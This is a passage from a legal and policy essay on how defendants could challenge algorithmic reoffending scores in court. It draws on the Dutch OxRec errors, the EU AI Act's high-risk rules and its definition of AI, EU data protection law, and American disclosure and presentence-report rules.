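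Even then, a disagreement between two tools does not show which one is wrong. Lasagni and Contissa expect judges to compare the results using human reasoning, but they also argue that judges lack the skills to review such assessments. If Z gives a lower risk than X, the judge's best reason for choosing Z may be that it favours the defendant.

The most serious weakness is that both tools can share the same bias. Suppose 20% of people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police detect half of the new offences in one and a quarter in the other:

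| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 20% | 20% |
| Share the police detect | 50% | 25% |
| Reoffending in the records | 10% | 5% |

If two companies build their tools from the same police records, both tools could rate people from A as twice as risky, even if the companies use different methods and make no coding mistakes. A defendant from A who asked for the second tool would then be worse off, because the agreement would make the first score look more reliable. Detecting the fault would require other evidence, such as surveys that ask people about crimes the police never recorded.

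To find coding mistakes, a second team could write its own program for the same published formula, which is simpler than building a rival tool. The two programs should agree exactly, so even a one-point difference would reveal a fault in at least one of them. The Inspectorate's simulation was essentially this kind of check. It would cost little for a formula like the OxRec's, but nobody outside the company could do it for COMPAS while its weights remain secret.

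### Reopening past decisions

In the Netherlands, the state secretary told parliament that it was impossible to establish afterwards whether the mistakes had changed probation officers' advice, let alone whether they had changed decisions. Officers always use human judgment, which nobody can reconstruct later. Yet the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a briefing for the state secretary, states that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial.

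The state secretary is right that nobody can now recover an officer's thoughts from 2019. But the service could still calculate what the score should have been. The Inspectorate notes that the service could have retrained the OxRec on data it had collected since 2018, so it appears to have kept the answers. A review could take four steps:

1. Run the stored answers through the corrected program.
2. List everyone whose correct band is lower than the one the court received.
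3. Notify those who are still in prison or under conditions, and their lawyers.
4. Let a court reconsider the decision if the wrong score may have affected it.

The list could be long. If only 5% of the reports had given too high a band, that would be more than 2,000 reports a year. Restricting the review to people still serving a sentence would reduce the work considerably. The courts could start with judgments that mention OxRec, but they should also check the others, because a judge may have followed an officer's advice without naming the tool behind it.

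Mistakes that made people seem less dangerous than they were need a different response. Struijs asked how many serious violent offenders had been released early because of the faults, and the state secretary could not give a number. It would be unfair to lengthen a final sentence because the authority's own software was wrong. But the service can reassess people who are still under supervision and adjust the help or monitoring they receive.

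Staged review would make such a search much easier, because the provisional view and written reasons would already show which decisions the score had changed.

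## Which steps existing law already requires

Several laws already require parts of staged review. Most of them regulate a tool before a court starts using it, or require an explanation for the defendant after the judge has decided. Fewer rules cover the period in between, when an objection could still change the decision.

### Which court tools the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed of these laws, places strict duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Two entries in its list of such systems, Annex III, matter for criminal courts. Point 6(d) covers tools that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending. Point 8(a) covers tools that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts.

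Although point 6 is about law enforcement, the European Commission's page of examples, *Law Enforcement*, includes tools that criminal courts, probation officers and prisons use to estimate reoffending. Transcription software would not be high-risk in the EU, but a program like Taiwan's would, because the Commission lists programs that draft judgments under point 8(a).

The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not tools that profile people. Describing a reoffending score as preparation for the judge's decision therefore doesn't exempt it. Human involvement doesn't change the classification either, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

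Some exempt software could be useful in staged review. One tool among the Commission's examples flags mismatched dates in a probation officer's risk form. It might have caught the burglar's outdated bail entry if it had had access to the order ending his bail. Another compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft seems to miss. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that point 8(a) does not cover software used by lawyers, because they do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The parties could therefore use AI for their own analysis without bringing it under point 8(a).

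Courts do not have to follow these examples. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026.

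The Act also bans tools that rely solely on profiling a person to predict whether they will offend. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch Inspectorate's report, found that OxRec appears at first sight to fall under this ban. The ban does not apply because the probation officer's final estimate does not rest on profiling alone. An officer who simply copied the score would therefore undermine the main reason the tool is lawful.

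### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months for tools in Annex III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

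| Rule | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, though its practical effect is uncertain |
| High-risk rules for new tools in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for tools that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

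The extra time for existing tools rewards early purchases. If a company lawfully supplies a scoring program to one court in November 2027, it can supply the same program to other courts in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. All these courts would still have to comply by August 2030.

It could also discourage improvements, since a significant redesign makes the duties apply sooner. Retraining OxRec on Dutch data, which the Inspectorate recommends doing periodically, might count as a significant redesign, though repairing a program so that it follows its published formula probably would not.

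Organisations must already support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the July amendment they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A court could probably meet this duty with a short course, even if some judges still did not understand deciles afterwards.

### What makers and users of a tool must do

The Act divides its high-risk duties between the provider, who develops the tool, and the deployer, the authority that uses it. Under the human oversight rule in *Article 14* (European Commission), the provider must enable the people overseeing a tool to understand its limits and to interpret or disregard its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight.

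Article 14's awareness rule is a weaker protection than a sealed score because it does not require the officer to form a view before seeing the result. The makers of the Dutch software, for example, might claim to comply by adding a warning to the screen that shows the OxRec result. Article 14 also gives the parties no right to challenge the output.

The deployer's duties, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, come closer to particular stages, but each leaves a gap:

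| Duty | What it would mean for the burglar |
|---|---|
| Use input data that are relevant and sufficiently representative | His bail entry was relevant but false, so this duty may not help him |
| Keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months | The logs could disappear before his eighteen months of supervision end, unless other law requires longer storage |
| Tell people that they are subject to a high-risk tool | For law enforcement uses, a weaker rule from EU data protection law applies |
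| Suspend a tool if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions | Staff would have to stop using a scoring program they had reason to think was faulty |

The last duty would have made it much harder for the Dutch probation service to justify using OxRec for seven months after the Inspectorate's warning.

Article 13 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice, sets the weaker rule on notice. It requires authorities to provide information about how they process personal data, but it does not mention scores, and national law can allow authorities to delay or withhold some of this information. A defendant may therefore learn less about a reoffending score than a job applicant learns about software that sorts CVs.

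Public authorities may not use a high-risk tool that is missing from the EU's database. But tools listed under law enforcement go into a non-public section, so a defence lawyer could not look one up. The 2026 amendment lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request a tool's documentation through the supervisory authority. An equality body could use this power to investigate a tool on behalf of everyone it affects, though probably not in time for a particular defendant's hearing.

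The amendment also allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias, but it does not require them to look for it. If OxRec counts as AI, the Dutch probation service could use this power to check whether neighbourhood scores disadvantage minorities.

### An explanation that comes too late

*Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the person affected their main right under the Act. If a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk tool's output, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the person can demand an explanation of the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of "the decision taken". The explanation could help the burglar appeal, but he could not use it to correct his bail entry before the sentence.

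A defendant might not be entitled to an explanation. In the Netherlands, the probation service runs OxRec, but the judge decides. If only the probation service counts as the deployer, Article 86 may not apply, because the deployer has not taken the decision. A court could close this gap by holding that a judge who relies on a score is also using the tool and is therefore a deployer.

The date from which defendants can use Article 86 is also uncertain. The article formally took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not change that date. But the right applies only if the tool is high-risk, and the provisions that classify tools as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The extra time for existing tools also covers the Act's rules generally, so a defendant scored by an older tool might have to wait until 2030. A defendant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list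 in Annex III, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on this argument alone.

### Whether a simple formula counts as AI

These duties apply only if the tool is AI. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, "may" adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. The Dutch probation service argued that OxRec falls outside this definition because it does not keep learning. The Inspectorate rejected this argument because the word "may" makes adaptation optional.

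Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree with the Inspectorate on that point but think the harder question is what "infers" means. A pocket calculator also turns inputs into an output, so the word must require something more. The Inspectorate thinks OxRec qualifies because its developers worked out its weights from the records of 37,100 former Swedish prisoners, labelled by whether and when each reoffended. This is supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from cases with known outcomes.

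The opposing argument is that people had already decided most of the formula. OxRec's Cox model, a type of formula from the 1970s for estimating patients' survival, has the form

rate of reoffending = baseline rate × e^(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃)

where each x is a fact about the person. The developers chose the facts and how to combine them, and the computer estimated only the weights, w. A neural network could discover by itself that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. In a Cox model, someone would have to add a term for that combination.

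This difference does not clearly separate statistics from machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues point out that many spam filters use naive Bayes, which computer scientists generally call machine learning even though it also estimates weights within a structure fixed in advance. Data scientists may use the term machine learning for the same kind of method that criminologists call statistics.

The Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt that this exclusion helps the probation service, because no simple rule of thumb could reproduce OxRec's results.

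The Inspectorate decided that the STATIC-99R and two related tools for sexual offences are not AI, because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues are unconvinced, because they think the exception for human-made rules is meant for software that sorts or filters records, such as a search for every customer who bought a particular product last month. The Inspectorate also weakens the distinction by describing how the STATIC-99R's developers looked for the factors most closely linked to sexual reoffending and gave each a fixed number of points. Data therefore shaped that tool as well.

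| Tool | How it gets its weights | Narrow reading of "infers" | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | A program learns the rule from past cases | AI | AI |
| OxRec | A program estimates weights in a structure that people chose | Possibly not AI | AI |
| STATIC-99R in software | People assign points after studying data | Not AI | Possibly AI |
| Any points form that staff fill in and add up on paper | People assign points | Not AI, because no machine is involved | Not AI, for the same reason |

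The burglar's form could therefore fall outside the Act while it is on paper, but inside it once the probation service puts the same points into a program. A wrong bail entry would harm him equally in both cases.

Bijlsma and colleagues argue that a broad reading of the AI Act's definition of an AI system could make the Act a law on statistics that affects ordinary formulas in schools, banks and hospitals. But a narrow reading would leave out scores that can affect a person's liberty, a use the Act expressly lists as high-risk. The Commission leans towards the broad reading. It told two members of the European Parliament that neither the definition nor the recital explaining it explicitly excludes statistical methods. The Court of Justice will have to settle the question, and authorities in 27 countries could disagree in the meantime.

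For reoffending tools, the broad reading seems better. Most of the tools in use rely on older statistical methods, so a narrow reading would exclude much of what point 6(d) appears to cover. The burden on other fields may also be smaller than the phrase "a law on statistics" suggests, because the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk uses. Still, a rule for criminal courts would be easier to apply if it covered any computed forecast about a defendant, whether or not it came from AI.

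### Data protection law and the right to correct a record

Most of this dispute does not arise under Directive 2016/680, because it covers personal data in criminal justice whatever method produces the score. Article 11 bans solely automated decisions, with exceptions. Under the directive's introductory text, the safeguards for those exceptions should let people express their point of view, obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. But Article 11 rarely applies in court, because a judge takes part in the decision.

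A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice could widen the legal limits on automated decisions. The Court held that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces a credit score, that can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. A defendant could argue that a reoffending score is also an automated decision if the judge relies heavily on it. But the Court was interpreting the EU's general data protection law, so a court would have to extend the ruling to criminal justice.

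Article 16 of the directive is more useful for stage 2. It gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay, so the burglar could ask to have his bail entry corrected before the hearing. Article 7 requires authorities to distinguish, as far as possible, facts from personal assessments. An evaluator's opinion that a prisoner has "notable disciplinary issues" should therefore not look like an official record.

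The directive does not require a judge to wait while an authority considers a correction, so a defendant could be sentenced on the basis of an entry that is later corrected. It also lets states apply their own criminal procedure when the data are in a case file.

### Italy, the Council of Europe and court guidelines

When Italian courts use AI, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 reserves for the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. This prevents a court from letting a program decide a sentence, but the article does not specify how the magistrate should use an output or when the parties may see it. A magistrate who read a program's recommended sentence first and then adopted it would still be the one who made the decision.

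The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, gives more weight to contesting a result. It binds only states that ratify it, and it needed five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. Under Article 14, affected people should receive enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. The treaty leaves the timing to national law. Its definition of AI also depends on the word "infers", so the OxRec dispute could arise under the treaty.

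The Council of Europe's 2018 judicial charter is only guidance, but it goes further on timing. It recommends clearly telling people if AI has processed their case before or during the proceedings, and giving them a right to object so that a court hears the case directly. A defendant could then object early, but mainly to the use of AI rather than to a particular input or score.

UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals, published in December 2025, are also voluntary. Their principles include human oversight and the ability to contest results, but a defendant cannot enforce them. In India, the Kerala High Court's July 2025 policy for district courts is stricter. It forbids judges to use AI tools to reach findings, orders or judgments, so judges who follow it have no AI-recommended sentence to review. It also requires courts to record every use of AI.

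### American rules on disclosure and objections

Idaho has one of the strongest disclosure laws for risk tools. Since 2019, it has required the data and documents used to build or validate a pretrial tool to be open to public inspection and testing. A party can review all the calculations behind the defendant's score, and the developer cannot use trade secrecy to block disclosure. But the right to review the calculations arises when a court "has considered" the tool, which could be too late to affect the first bail decision. The law also does not cover tools used only at sentencing.

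California's law, also from 2019, requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the factors, scoring and weights. A defence lawyer can therefore obtain much of the material for stages 1 and 5 without asking a judge. Like Idaho's law, it covers only pretrial tools, and it creates no separate hearing at which to use the material.

The closest binding rule to stage 2 has nothing to do with AI. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 32 governs presentence reports in American federal courts and sets out a timetable:

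1. The probation officer gives the report to both sides at least 35 days before sentencing, unless the defendant agrees to less time.
2. Either side has 14 days to object in writing.
3. The officer can investigate the objections and revise the report.
4. At least seven days before sentencing, the officer sends the judge the report and a list of unresolved objections.
5. The judge rules on each disputed matter, or finds that no ruling is necessary because it will not affect the sentence.

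If a report contained the burglar's form, his lawyer could use this procedure to correct the bail entry and dispute the score before the judge decided. But Rule 32 does not entitle her to the tool's weights or validation data, nor does it prevent the judge from seeing the score.

### The six stages compared with the rules

The middle column includes the convention because it binds only the states that ratify it.

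| Stage | Binding rules that already apply | Binding later, or only on some states | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice and disclosure | Idaho and California: agencies and developers must open pretrial tools to scrutiny | AI Act: deployers must register tools and give notice, with weaker rules for law enforcement | Judicial charter: tell people about earlier AI processing |
| 2. Challenge to inputs | Directive 2016/680: authorities must correct inaccurate data. Rule 32: federal judges must deal with disputed facts | AI Act: deployers must use relevant and representative data | No specific procedure |
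| 3. Own analysis before the output | None | None | None |
| 4. Release and comparison | None | AI Act: providers must enable users to interpret the output | No specific procedure |
| 5. Challenge to the output | Rule 32: parties can dispute a score in a presentence report | Convention: states must ensure that people have enough information to contest a decision | Judicial charter: a right to object. UNESCO: contestability |
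| 6. Reasoned decision | Italy: the magistrate must decide. *Loomis*: Wisconsin judges must explain what else supports the sentence | AI Act: deployers must explain a decision on request | UNESCO: human oversight |

None of the binding AI laws covered here requires a court to hear a challenge to a tool's output before deciding. The AI Act instead provides for safeguards in the tool before it is used and an explanation for the defendant after the decision. Stronger rights to object before the decision come from general criminal procedure, such as Rule 32, and from the right to comment under human rights law.

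Adding the missing protection may not require a new AI law. A legislature could require every presentence report to list a tool's inputs, points and local validation results, and let the parties dispute them under the existing timetable for objections. That would provide most of what stages 2 and 5 require. Stage 3 would need a separate rule, because under the ordinary timetable the judge receives the score with the rest of the report.
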